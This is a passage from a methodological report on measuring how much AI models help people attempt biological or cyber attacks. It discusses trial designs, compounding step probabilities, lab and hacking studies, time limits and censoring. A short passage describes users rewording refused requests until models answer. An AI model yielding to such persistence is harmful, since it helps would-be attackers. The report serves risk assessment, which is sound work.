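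That conclusion depends on how far apart the two kinds of team would have been without AI, which the exercise could not measure. In place of a control arm, graders made an informed guess that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, compared with 16 hours with it. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the two specialist teams marginally outscored the three generalist teams, although the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. With only two or three teams on each side, different participants could have changed the order. Both exercises are consistent with AI narrowing the gap between specialists and generalists, but they cannot show by how much.

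### Whether to test experts or novices first

Most of the larger trials have recruited novices. Hong and colleagues, for example, tested 153 novices in the laboratory. Critics of this focus argue that expert uplift matters more and comes first.

They argue that experts will benefit from AI before novices do. An expert knows what to ask, can recognise a wrong answer and already has most of the skills a project needs, so a model that fills one or two gaps may be enough. A novice using the same model still has dozens of gaps left. On this argument, experts will have been benefiting for months or years by the time a trial shows novices succeeding, so a developer that waits for novice uplift before strengthening its safeguards will have waited too long.

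Two past cases give the argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate training in science. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. The most concerning people may be those with some relevant training who are stuck on a particular problem.

The main reply is that there are far more novices. To see how much this matters, suppose that a country has 100,000 experts and 100 million novices, and that one person in a million in each group would attempt an attack. That gives an average of 0.1 expert attackers and 100 novice attackers. The expected number of extra successes is:

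extra successes = number of attackers × risk difference

If AI raises the experts' success rate from 10% to 40%, it adds 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 successes. If it raises the novices' rate from 0.01% to 0.1%, it adds 100 × 0.0009 = 0.09, three times as many. But if the novices' rate reaches only 0.02%, AI adds 0.01 successes among them, and the experts account for most of the increase. These figures are invented, and which group accounts for more of the increase depends on novice success rates that are far too low for any practical trial to measure.

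The two sides are partly answering different questions. The number of novices affects how much harm AI could eventually add, while the critics' strongest point is about when a warning would come. A developer that wants an early warning should test people with relevant training, even if it expects most of the eventual danger to come from novices.

It is less clear whether experts gain more. Several of the specialists who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic felt that it helped most where the user knew least, though one cautioned that people may simply be worse at spotting errors outside their own field. With Mythos 5, by contrast, Anthropic found that people with more expertise gained more from the model in scientific chemistry work. Neither observation comes from a trial that randomly assigned AI to both novices and experts on the same task, which would be needed to answer the question. The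 expert trials described here also tested written plans, so they don't show how much AI would help an experienced biologist with lab work.

### Comparing each expert with themselves

Experts are harder to study than novices because they differ so much from one another. A recent PhD graduate and a professor with 20 years in virology both count as experts, and if one group in a small trial happens to get more professors, it may do better for that reason alone. Large, randomly assigned groups would even this out, but experts are scarce and expensive. The critique of the Mythos 5.1 assessment says biologists who specialise in machine learning are paid $150 to $250 an hour. At $200 an hour, 100 of them working for 16 hours each would cost $320,000 in wages. The same trial with novices, at the $28 an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid for non-programming tasks, would cost about $45,000.

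One proposed solution is a *crossover design*, in which each expert does one task with the internet only and a different task of similar difficulty with AI. Half start with AI and half without it. Researchers then compare each person's two scores. Because an expert's experience raises both scores, it cancels out in the difference between them.

The saving can be large. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between a person's two scores, which is close to 1 when the people who do best on one task also do best on the other. If AI helps everyone by a similar amount, then for the same precision:

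people needed in a crossover = people needed in an ordinary trial × (1 − ρ) ÷ 2

If the correlation between each expert's scores under the two conditions is 0.75, a crossover study with ten experts is as precise as a study that splits 80 experts into two separate groups. The crossover needs (1 − 0.75)/2, or one eighth, as many experts. The division by two is there because each expert works under both conditions.

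The weakness is that people may do better on the second task because they practiced on the first. Alternating the order corrects for this if practice helps equally whether people start with or without AI. Suppose that AI adds 20 points and practice adds 5. People who start without AI score 25 points higher with it, those who start with AI score 15 points higher with it, and the average is the correct 20.

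But an expert who uses AI first may learn a technique from it and then use it in the session without AI. If this adds another 6 points to the second score, the people who start with AI show a difference of only 9 points. The average falls to 17, and the trial underestimates the uplift. In a drug trial, researchers can wait for the first drug to leave the body before giving the second, but waiting won't make an expert forget a useful technique.

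In Zhang and colleagues' study, ten novices alternated between working with and without AI on related biology questions for two months. Anything they learned from AI could have helped them when they later worked without it, which would make AI look less useful than it was.

Crossovers therefore suit short tasks where doing one helps little with the other. Researchers should also vary which task people do with AI, in case one is harder. Separate groups are safer for a long project, where learning is part of what AI provides. Researchers can still reduce chance differences between the groups by sorting experts by degree and years of experience, then randomly assigning AI access within each category.

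### What a hacking competition can show

Cybersecurity has a much larger comparison across skill levels, but AI was not assigned at random. In November 2025, Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking practice and training, held a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. Teams entered either as human-only teams or as AI teams, in which people supervised AI agents. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* analyses the 1,078 teams that attempted at least one challenge. Of the 120 AI teams, 87 (about 73%) solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 of the 958 human-only teams (about 46%).

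Hack The Box's headline figure is that AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of human teams. The company calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which gives hard challenges a lot of influence. If AI teams solved one challenge 40% of the time and another 4% of the time, while human teams solved them 20% and 0.5% of the time, the ratios would be 2 and 8. The average would be 5, yet the AI teams would have solved only about 2.1 times as many challenges per team. When Hack The Box looked only at teams that had solved at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of about 1.7.

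None of these figures measures uplift, because the teams chose whether to use AI. A team that could connect an agent to the contest and supervise it for three days may have been more skilled or determined from the start. The human-only group may also have attracted more casual entrants, and over half of its teams solved nothing.

If some people in the human-only group used AI, that could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* describes competitors in cybersecurity contests adopting AI quickly, sometimes using systems they could not fully supervise.

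Hack The Box also reports that the AI advantage shrank from 3.2 times among all teams to 1.69 times among the top 5%, and concludes that AI adds speed more than ability for elite teams. But it defined elite teams by their ranking in the same contest, which reflects the effect of AI as well as skill. A mediocre team with an excellent agent could count as elite. If the company took the top 5% of AI teams and human teams separately, the elite AI group contained only six teams. The best human team also solved all 36 challenges, four more than the best AI team, so AI could not have increased the number it solved.

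Accounts of the contest disagree about speed. Hack The Box describes AI teams as 43% faster across all teams that solved challenges, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as slightly slower on average. The times cover only the teams that solved a given challenge, so if AI enabled weaker teams to solve it slowly, those teams would lower the AI side's average speed even though AI had helped them.

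To find out whether AI helps experts less than novices, the organisers would have needed to measure each team's skill before the contest and then randomly assign AI access within each skill level. RAND's much smaller cyber trial came closer to that design because it reported results for novices separately from those for technical participants.

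## Short tasks and whole projects

Someone who wants to cause serious harm has to complete many steps, and failing at any essential step usually makes the whole project fail. Most uplift studies cover only some of those steps, or cover all of them only on paper. The uplift at one step can be much smaller or much larger than the uplift for the whole project, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the project the study covered.

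### When every step has to work

Suppose that success at one step does not change the chance of success at any other. Then:

chance of completing the project = chance at step 1 × chance at step 2 × … × chance at the last step

Someone with an 80% chance of succeeding at each of a project's ten steps completes the project 10.7% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If AI raises the chance at each step to 90%, the person completes it 34.9% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Multiplying the success rate at each step by 1.125 therefore multiplies the success rate for the project by about 3.25.

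The table applies the same improvement, from 80% to 90% per step, to projects of different lengths.

| Number of steps | Completed without AI | Completed with AI | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 1.125 | 10 points |
| 3 | 51.2% | 72.9% | 1.42 | 22 points |
| 5 | 32.8% | 59.0% | 1.80 | 26 points |
| 10 | 10.7% | 34.9% | 3.25 | 24 points |
| 20 | 1.2% | 12.2% | 10.5 | 11 points |

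The risk ratio grows with the length of the project, because each extra step multiplies it by 1.125. The risk difference grows at first and then shrinks, because few people complete a very long project even with AI.

A modest uplift on a short task is hard to dismiss because it can compound across a whole project. In its 2025 planning trial, Anthropic treated a fivefold uplift as a sign of significant additional risk. In a project with ten equally difficult steps, AI would reach that level by multiplying the success rate at each step by only about 1.17, for example from 80% to 94%. Researchers who tested only one step might reasonably call that uplift small.

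### Bottleneck steps

The calculation changes if AI helps with most of the steps but not the hardest one. Suppose a project has nine steps that AI can help with and one physical step at which people succeed 5% of the time, with or without AI. If AI raises the success rate on each of the other nine from 80% to 95%, the chance of completing the project goes from 0.7% to 3.2%. That is an uplift of 4.7 times, but only about 25 extra successes among 1,000 people who try.

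Without the physical step, the same nine improvements would raise the success rate from 13.4% to 63.0%. The risk ratio would still be 4.7, but there would be almost 500 extra successes per 1,000 people. A bottleneck that AI does not affect therefore shrinks the difference in success rates without changing the risk ratio. It also keeps the project's success rate from rising above 5%, even with perfect help on the other nine steps.

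Once AI has made the nine steps easy, the remaining physical step matters most. Raising its success rate from 5% to 10% would add more than three percentage points to the project's success rate, while raising all nine others from 95% to 100% would add less than two. A study that leaves out the hardest step could therefore miss the change that would matter most, though measuring only that step would miss the gains that accumulate across the others.

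In the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic said the processes that concern it are prone to failure and often contain one or more bottlenecks. It studied several of these bottlenecks and estimated how often people would complete the whole process with and without the model. Anthropic was unsure how uplift in a trial translates into real-world uplift, and its best estimates came from a probabilistic model. It was also unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge, which is a major uncertainty if the hardest step is physical.

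### When success at one step predicts success at the next

These calculations assume that the steps are independent. In practice, a careful and persistent person will probably do better at all of them, so people who pass one step are more likely than others to pass the next.

Suppose that half the participants succeed at each step 99% of the time and the other half succeed 61% of the time. The average is still 80%, but the skilled half complete all ten steps 90% of the time and the unskilled half less than 1% of the time. About 46% of all participants therefore complete the project, compared with 10.7% in the simple calculation.

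Now suppose that AI raises the unskilled half from 61% to 81% at each step and does nothing for the skilled half. The average success rate per step rises from 80% to 90%, as in the earlier example, but the share who complete the project rises only from 46% to 51%, an uplift of 1.13 times instead of 3.25. A researcher who knew only the average success rates per step could not tell which uplift to expect.

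Limited time can have the opposite effect. If participants have a fixed number of weeks, those who spend most of them mastering one task have less time for the others, so fewer people may finish everything than the simple calculation predicts.

Researchers can calculate the success rate for a whole project even when its steps are not independent. They multiply the success rate at the first step by the success rate at the second *among people who passed the first*, and so on. This requires following the same people from one step to the next, rather than studying each step separately.

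### Written plans

A study can cover a whole project with the fewest resources by asking people to plan it. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early RAND study of this kind. Teams of three researchers played attackers, and each team wrote a plan for one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had an AI model, a different one for each team. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the work.

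Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans on a scale from 1, for a plan that could not work, to 9, for a plan without flaws. Mouton and colleagues combined the two kinds of score with a geometric mean:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan that scores 1 for biology and 9 for operations gets a viability score of 3, while an ordinary average would give it 5. Under this formula, as when steps are multiplied, strength in one part of a plan cannot make up for failure in another.

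Plans averaged 3.52 for the internet-only teams and 3.30 for the teams with AI. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. All the plans scored below the scale's "satisfactory" range.

This result applies to the models of summer 2023 with their safeguards on. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to ordinary searching. Some users of the other model found that checking its answers took up the time it had saved. The study also had only four internet-only teams, and differences between people appeared to matter more than access to AI. Two extra teams with AI but little knowledge of biology or language models produced the worst and third-worst of the study's 15 plans.

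Another extra team, of experienced AI users, produced the best plan, with a score of 5.24. Judging by its chat logs, the team seems to have earned its biology score mainly by reading academic papers carefully. The 5.24 is less reliable than the other teams' scores because only four experts marked the plan and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

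Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating the findings as conclusive. Mouton and colleagues had recommended testing more models and more teams, and they had not measured how far the models were from being useful.

Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, in which groups of 8 to 10 people worked for up to two days, gave a very different result. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of steps. The control group averaged 25% of the marks. The group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times, and a group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 1.70 times.

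Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable. The Opus 4 result was below that level, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. That was sensible, because the trial had so few participants that a slightly different group could have produced a result above 2.8.

Every participant's plan, with or without AI, contained critical failures, so there was no uplift in the share of participants who produced a workable plan. However, Opus 4 more than doubled the average share of marks. The marks show that people with AI got closer to a working plan, but not how many more of them would have produced one.

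Suppose a plan has ten essential steps, and a person's average mark is their chance of getting each step right. Someone with an average mark of 25% would get all ten right about once in a million attempts, and someone with 63% about once in 100. An average mark 2.5 times higher would then make a working plan about 10,000 times more likely, although the chance of producing one would rise by only about one percentage point.

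In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, Anthropic presents its result as an update to the RAND study and notes that models had become much better since 2023. That improvement probably explains much of the difference in results, but the studies also differed in other ways. Anthropic removed the model's safeguards, so refusals did not hinder participants. Its participants had days instead of weeks, which may have favoured AI if its main benefit was quicker research. Deloitte scored individual steps, while RAND's experts judged whether a plan as a whole was feasible. Separating these explanations would require a trial that gave both generations of models to similar people under the same rules.

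Neither study tested whether anyone could carry out a plan. Anthropic calls written trials much weaker proxies for real situations, where success also depends on hands-on knowledge, access to materials and persistence.

### One laboratory procedure

A laboratory trial tests whether people can do the work, not just describe it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to put a piece of DNA into bacteria and get the bacteria to make a protein. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

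The procedure took three days, and participants had to pass each day before starting the next. They could make two attempts.

| Stage | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day one, first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Passed day two, first attempt | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Passed day three, first attempt | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Completed the procedure on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
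| Completed it within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The second day was the bottleneck in both groups. Everyone who passed it on the first attempt later finished, and most of the gap between the groups arose on that day.

The risk ratio depends heavily on what counts as success. It is 3 for completing the procedure on the first attempt, 1.33 for completing it within two attempts and 1.5 for producing the confirmed protein. With five people in each group, one person's result can change any of these ratios greatly. Even if AI made no difference, the AI group would lead by at least three to one about a quarter of the time by chance.

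The researchers also offered expert help to participants who were stuck. This let the researchers observe more of the procedure, but the results do not show what either group could have done without that help. If the control group needed more help than the AI group, the help probably made AI look less useful than it was.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies are mainly valuable for showing how AI helps or misleads people. While developing the pilot, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It told participants to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to fix that problem, but participants found its replies so long that reading them slowed their work. Experts marking a written plan would probably not notice either problem.

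In Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot, all eight participants, including those who had only the internet, did surprisingly well at basic procedures, which left little room for AI to improve the results. Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on knowledge may be less of a barrier than many people had suggested. The procedures may also have been too easy to be informative about harder ones.

To avoid this, Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete. But if the task is also too hard for people with AI, the study will have a floor effect. They suggest dividing the procedure into segments and having participants attempt every segment, even after failing an earlier one. Researchers can then see where AI makes a difference even if nobody completes the whole procedure.

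### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Active Site's trial covered a sequence of procedures that together resemble building a virus from its genetic code. Over 39 sessions in the summer of 2025, 77 novices worked with AI and the internet and 76 with only the internet. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but about four in five were undergraduates and half were studying biological sciences, so they were not typical members of the public.

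Researchers gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. The laboratory had all the necessary equipment, and staff taught participants how to work safely but not how to use the equipment. Participants had to find a method, choose materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones, and learn from their own mistakes. They could make as many attempts as they liked. Before random assignment, everyone took a four-hour course in using AI.

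There were five tasks. Cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production formed the core sequence, and the researchers had decided in advance that finishing all three would be the main measure of success. The virus was harmless and could not copy itself.

| Task | What it involved | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | Measuring tiny amounts of liquid accurately | 78% | 82% |
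| Cell culture | Keeping human cells alive over several generations | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | Assembling pieces of DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | Making a harmless virus in human cells | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | Cell culture, cloning and virus production | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the control group and four in the AI group completed the core sequence. Hong and colleagues therefore found no sign that AI helped novices finish it, but too few people finished to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

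The clearest difference was in cell culture, where the AI group's success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher, a risk ratio of 1.25. This narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions or had finished all the tasks, the gap was 17 points and statistically significant, but this comparison is less reliable because it leaves out people who dropped out. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture sooner and with fewer attempts, which makes a real benefit more likely.

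Even so, the benefit was far smaller than on written work. The odds ratio for cell culture was about 1.8, compared with the 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues found for biology questions and computer tasks.

One reason for the gap appeared in the cloning task. Participants with AI requested their first set of materials sooner than the control group, but did not request the right ones any sooner. The models often recommended the wrong materials or made errors with DNA sequences, and novices were unlikely to notice. In the cell culture task, the heaviest AI users were not clearly more successful than the lightest.

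The results also show why researchers cannot estimate the success rate for a whole project by multiplying the rates for its separate tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the chance of completing the core sequence as the product of the chances for its three tasks. Multiplying the rates in the table gives 1.2% for the control group and 2.0% for the AI group, or about one person in each, but five people in the control group and four in the AI group finished.

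The trial's rules partly explain this, because participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture. But the same people also tended to do well at tasks that the rules did not connect. Five of the nine people in the control group who produced the virus also succeeded at cloning, compared with 18% of the whole group. People who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture, which suggests that general ability played a part.

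When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed a moderate correlation between success in cell culture and success in virus production. This raised the control group's predicted success rate for the core sequence from 13%, the product of their estimates for the three tasks, to 18.8%. The actual rate was much lower because cloning and virus production were much harder than the pilot work had suggested.

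Multiplying also gives the wrong uplift. The product for the AI group is about 1.6 times the product for the control group, but the AI group's actual completion rate was about 0.8 times the control group's. With nine finishers in total, chance could explain the discrepancy. Or AI may have mainly helped people who were going to fail at another task anyway, as in the example of the skilled and unskilled halves.

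### Counting steps instead of finished projects

When few people finish a task, most of the information in a trial comes from how far the others got. A pass/fail score treats someone who never started cloning the same as someone who assembled one of the two required pieces of DNA, although the second person was much closer to success.

Hong and colleagues measured partial progress in two ways. Before the trial, they set a milestone for each task that was easier to reach than full success. They later divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps, from starting a task to completing it.

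| Task | Reached milestone, internet only | Reached milestone, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 64.5% | 75.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Virus production | 13.2% | 13.0% |
| RNA quantification | 9.2% | 18.2% |

In the more detailed analysis, the share of participants who reached a given step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps, all except the final step of cloning. Active Site's own summary gives the figure as 16 of 17, which would match counting only the steps in the three core tasks. In a statistical model of how far each participant got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

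The AI group led at 21 of 22 steps, but the steps are not 22 separate pieces of evidence. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also reached the first four, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead at every later step. Suppose AI made no difference. If the steps were independent, a lead at 21 or more would occur about once in 180,000 trials. If all the steps within a task rose and fell together, the AI group would lead in all four tasks about once in 16 trials. The real figure lies somewhere between these two, and the evidence is weaker still because the same people attempted the different tasks.

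Step-by-step scoring is better at showing where people get stuck. In the cloning task, 22 people with AI reached the milestone and 12 of them succeeded. In the control group, 18 reached it and 14 succeeded. AI seems to have helped more people get partway, but a smaller share of them finished than in the control group.

The two groups of people who reached the milestone were no longer comparable, so the result doesn't show that AI made the final stage harder. If AI brought weaker participants that far, they would have been more likely to fail at the final stage whatever help they had. The numbers are also small enough that chance could explain the difference. Giving everyone a correct starting sample for the final stage, as in the segmented design that Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend, would keep the groups comparable.

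The choice of steps matters too. In three of the four tasks, one step was asking for materials, whether or not they were the right ones, so a participant could pass it by acting quickly on bad advice. A milestone measures partial progress only if everyone who succeeds at the task has to pass it, and the one for virus production didn't meet this condition. Fourteen people in the AI group succeeded at the task, but only ten reached the milestone, which was supposed to be easier. The two criteria measured different things, and Hong and colleagues had lowered the one for success after the trial, though before they knew who was in which group.

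A lead at the early steps also does not show how many more people would finish with extra time. Participants who were further along when the trial ended might have needed just another week to finish, or they might have reached a bottleneck they would never get past. Researchers can tell which only by testing later steps or running a longer trial.

Researchers should report both completion of the whole sequence and partial progress through it. Completion is closest to what matters for risk, but it discards most of the information from a trial when almost nobody succeeds. Partial progress makes better use of a small trial and shows which steps need further study, but an increase in it does not imply an equal increase in the chance of causing harm.

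### What the trial left out

Even Active Site's eight-week laboratory study covered only part of a project. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* notes that participants received all the laboratory materials they needed. They did not have to buy materials, avoid suppliers' checks or set up a laboratory. An attacker without access to an institution could fail at any of these steps before beginning the work that the study tested.

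Participants also did not have to join the tasks. In a real project, the DNA assembled at one stage becomes the starting material for the next, so an unnoticed mistake can ruin weeks of later work. Active Site supplied the DNA for virus production, so participants could try that task without having succeeded at cloning. Hong and colleagues also made cloning simpler than it often is in practice. Separating the tasks kept the trial safe, because no participant assembled the parts of a dangerous virus, but it means that the people who completed all three tasks did not show that they could run the whole process.

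The trial also simplified the task by using a virus that Active Site describes as generally easier to build than influenza. It did not test anything an attacker would have to do after making a virus to cause an outbreak.

How these omissions affect the measured uplift depends on whether AI would help with the missing steps. Suppose that AI raises success at the part of a project that a trial covers from 5% to 10%, and that people complete the rest 10% of the time with or without AI. Completion of the whole project then rises from 0.5% to 1%. The risk ratio is still 2, but the difference is half a percentage point instead of five. If AI also doubles the success rate for the missing steps, completion rises from 0.5% to 2%, and the true risk ratio is 4, twice the trial's estimate. If AI instead gives bad advice about those steps and halves their success rate, completion stays at 0.5%.

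## How much time participants get

Researchers also have to set a time limit. In an eight-week trial, someone who would have succeeded in the ninth week counts as a failure, just like someone who would never have succeeded. A longer limit usually raises the success rate in both groups, but rarely by the same amount, so the measured uplift changes.

### One task, several time limits

Suppose that 60% of people can complete a task without AI if they have enough time. The other 40% get stuck at an obstacle near the end, however long they have. The table compares people working without AI to people using one of two hypothetical AI systems. The first system doubles everyone's speed but doesn't help with the obstacle. The second doesn't speed anyone up but eventually gets most of the stuck people past the obstacle.

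| Time since the start | Completed without AI | Completed with the AI that doubles speed | Completed with the AI that helps at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 4 weeks | 30% | 55% | 30% |
| 8 weeks | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| 16 weeks | 60% | 60% | 90% |

The figures for each group form a *completion curve*, the share of people who have succeeded by each point in time. A two-week study would find that the faster AI triples the success rate and the other AI has no effect, while a 16-week study would find no uplift from the faster AI and 30 percentage points from the other. At eight weeks, both would show an uplift of five percentage points, even though only one of them helps people who have plenty of time.

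The risk ratio and the risk difference also change differently. For the faster AI, the ratio falls from 3.0 at two weeks to 1.8, 1.1 and finally 1.0, while the difference rises from 20 percentage points to 25, then falls to 5 and finally to 0.

Researchers can avoid relying on a measurement from one arbitrary moment by recording progress throughout a study. Zhang and colleagues asked participants at regular intervals for their best guess and their confidence in it, partly to find out when AI stops improving answers and when it starts to make them worse.

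A completion curve also shows how long each group takes to reach a given success rate. In the example, people with the faster AI reach 30% in two weeks instead of four, and 55% in four weeks instead of eight. They are twice as fast at both levels, even though the gap in success rates changes over time.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) applies this idea to a harmless programming task. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a piece of software run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

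A speed-up can be calculated only for levels that both groups reach. In the table, the group without AI never gets beyond 60%, so a speed ratio can't measure how much the second AI system helps the people who were stuck.

### Unfinished attempts

When a trial ends, researchers know that participants who haven't finished the task needed more time than the limit allowed, but not how much more or whether they would ever have succeeded. Statisticians call such results *censored*.

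Leaving people who don't finish out of the average can reverse the apparent effect of AI. Suppose a task has an eight-hour limit, and 10 of 100 people finish it without AI, taking three hours on average. With AI, those 10 would take two hours on average, and another 20 would finish in seven. The average time among people who finish would rise from 3 hours to 5.3, so AI would seem to slow people down, even though it helped 30 of them and hindered none.

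*Restricted mean time* avoids this problem by including everyone. It is the average time to success up to the cut-off, with unfinished participants counted at the cut-off itself:

restricted mean time = average of (time to success or the cut-off, whichever comes first)

In the example, the restricted mean falls from 7.5 hours without AI to 7.2 hours with it. This is the right direction, but the change is small because most people in both groups still count as taking eight hours. A different cut-off would give different averages, so restricted means from trials with different limits are not comparable.

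People who leave a trial early are also censored, but at the moment they leave. The usual way to include them is a *Kaplan–Meier curve*, which updates the estimate each time someone finishes, using only the people still taking part:

share unfinished = previous share unfinished × (1 − number who finish now ÷ number still taking part)

Suppose ten people start, two finish on day 10, two drop out on day 15, and three of the remaining six finish on day 20. The estimated share unfinished is 8/10 × 3/6 = 40%, so the estimated completion rate is 60%. Counting the two dropouts as failures would give 50%. The higher estimate assumes the dropouts would have done as well as the people who stayed, which is optimistic if they left because they were struggling.

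### Active Site's completion times

In the Active Site laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues counted dropouts as failures when comparing success rates, but treated them as censored when comparing completion times. The success rates therefore describe what happened in the trial, while the completion curves estimate what would have happened if nobody had left.

The table shows how long each task took. The median is the day by which half the group had succeeded. The cut-offs differ because the researchers released some tasks later than others, so participants had only about three weeks for RNA quantification in the eight-week trial.

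| Task | Cut-off, days | Median, internet only | Median, with AI | Restricted mean, internet only | Restricted mean, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 53 | 3 | 2 | 14.5 | 11.3 |
| Cell culture | 53 | 45 | 31 | 39.3 | 33.3 |
| Molecular cloning | 44 | Not reached | Not reached | 41.8 | 42.2 |
| Virus production | 39 | Not reached | Not reached | 37.0 | 35.6 |
| RNA quantification | 23 | Not reached | Not reached | 22.9 | 22.1 |
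| All three core tasks | 53 | Not reached | Not reached | 51.9 | 52.0 |

Measured by restricted mean time, the AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier (95% confidence interval 1 to 11 days, P = 0.02). This was the only significant difference among the six restricted means, and Hong and colleagues had classed all the time comparisons as exploratory.

The six-day gap partly reflects more people succeeding in the AI group, since each extra success replaces a count of 53 days with a smaller number, so it doesn't measure how much sooner successful participants finished. If dropouts count as people who never finished, the published figures imply that successful participants took about 28 days without AI and 24 with it. On this rough calculation, more people succeeding accounts for a little over half of the gap, and faster success accounts for the rest.

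Hong and colleagues also caution that participants worked on several tasks at once. Someone could finish cell culture early by postponing cloning, so the times partly reflect how people organised their work.

The micropipetting results look more like those of the AI that only doubles speed. Half of the AI group had passed by about day two and half of the control group by day three, but the success rates were close by the end of the trial. A two-day trial would probably have made AI look more important for this skill than the eight-week trial did.

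The restricted mean could hardly have shown a benefit for the core sequence, because only about 5% of the AI group finished it. Even if those participants had all finished on the first day, the group's average would have fallen by less than three days. Measuring time therefore does not solve the problem of very low completion rates.

The limit can also make people who finish one task faster more likely to succeed at another. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Someone who succeeded on day 31, the AI group's median, had about 22 days left for virus production, while someone who succeeded on day 45, the control group's median, had eight. The AI group produced the virus somewhat more often, though chance could explain the difference. This head start would have mattered less in a much longer trial.

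### Eight hours of hacking challenges

RAND's cyber trial for the UK AI Security Institute had a much shorter limit of eight hours. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three practice attacks, each covering an operation from start to finish. Participants were either novices or people with technical skills, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Aguirre and colleagues gave half of them access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the other half had no AI.

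On the easiest challenge, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder challenges, with or without AI. The uplift estimates for completing a challenge were generally not statistically significant, so the trial is only weak evidence that novices gain more from AI than technical participants do. If half the participants were novices, each comparison involved about 39 people with AI and 39 without, and the margin of error on an 18-point gain would be close to 20 points.

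Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were not statistically significant either. They also cover only people who finished, and those who finished with AI may have differed in skill from those who finished without it.

If AI made every novice 2.2 times faster and had no other effect, eight hours with AI would be worth about 17.6 hours without it. Novices could then have achieved the same 18-point gain without AI by working about 9.6 hours longer, and a criminal with a free week would gain far less from AI than the trial suggests. But if AI also helped people past obstacles that had stopped them completely, extra time would not substitute for AI. A trial with one cut-off and so few finishers cannot distinguish between these explanations.

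Novices gained most on the first questions of each challenge. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, more than it improved their performance throughout. Their explanation is plausible, but the time limit could produce the same pattern. If novices spent most of the day on the early questions, few would have reached the later ones, where AI might also have helped. Letting some participants start halfway through a challenge would test this.

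The AI agents in the retest by Sperisen and colleagues showed that the challenges could be completed within a day. The human participants lacked the necessary skill, and eight hours may have been too little time to acquire it.

Refusals also take up participants' time. Half of the participants with AI access had at least one request refused, and 40% of those refused needed three or more follow-up attempts. Rewording a request several times takes a significant share of an eight-hour trial but very little of a project lasting months. A short trial may therefore make safeguards look more effective than they would be against a patient user.

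A fixed time limit makes motivation harder to study. Participants in a trial have agreed to stay for the day, but a would-be attacker who makes no progress may give up after an hour. If early success with AI persuades more people to continue, AI increases the number of serious attempts as well as their success rate. RAND advises companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer because they have AI.

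### Learning during the study

During a study, participants can get better both at the task and at using AI. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a person who has never used generative AI will probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. A one-day trial with such people measures how much AI helps those who are new to both the task and AI.

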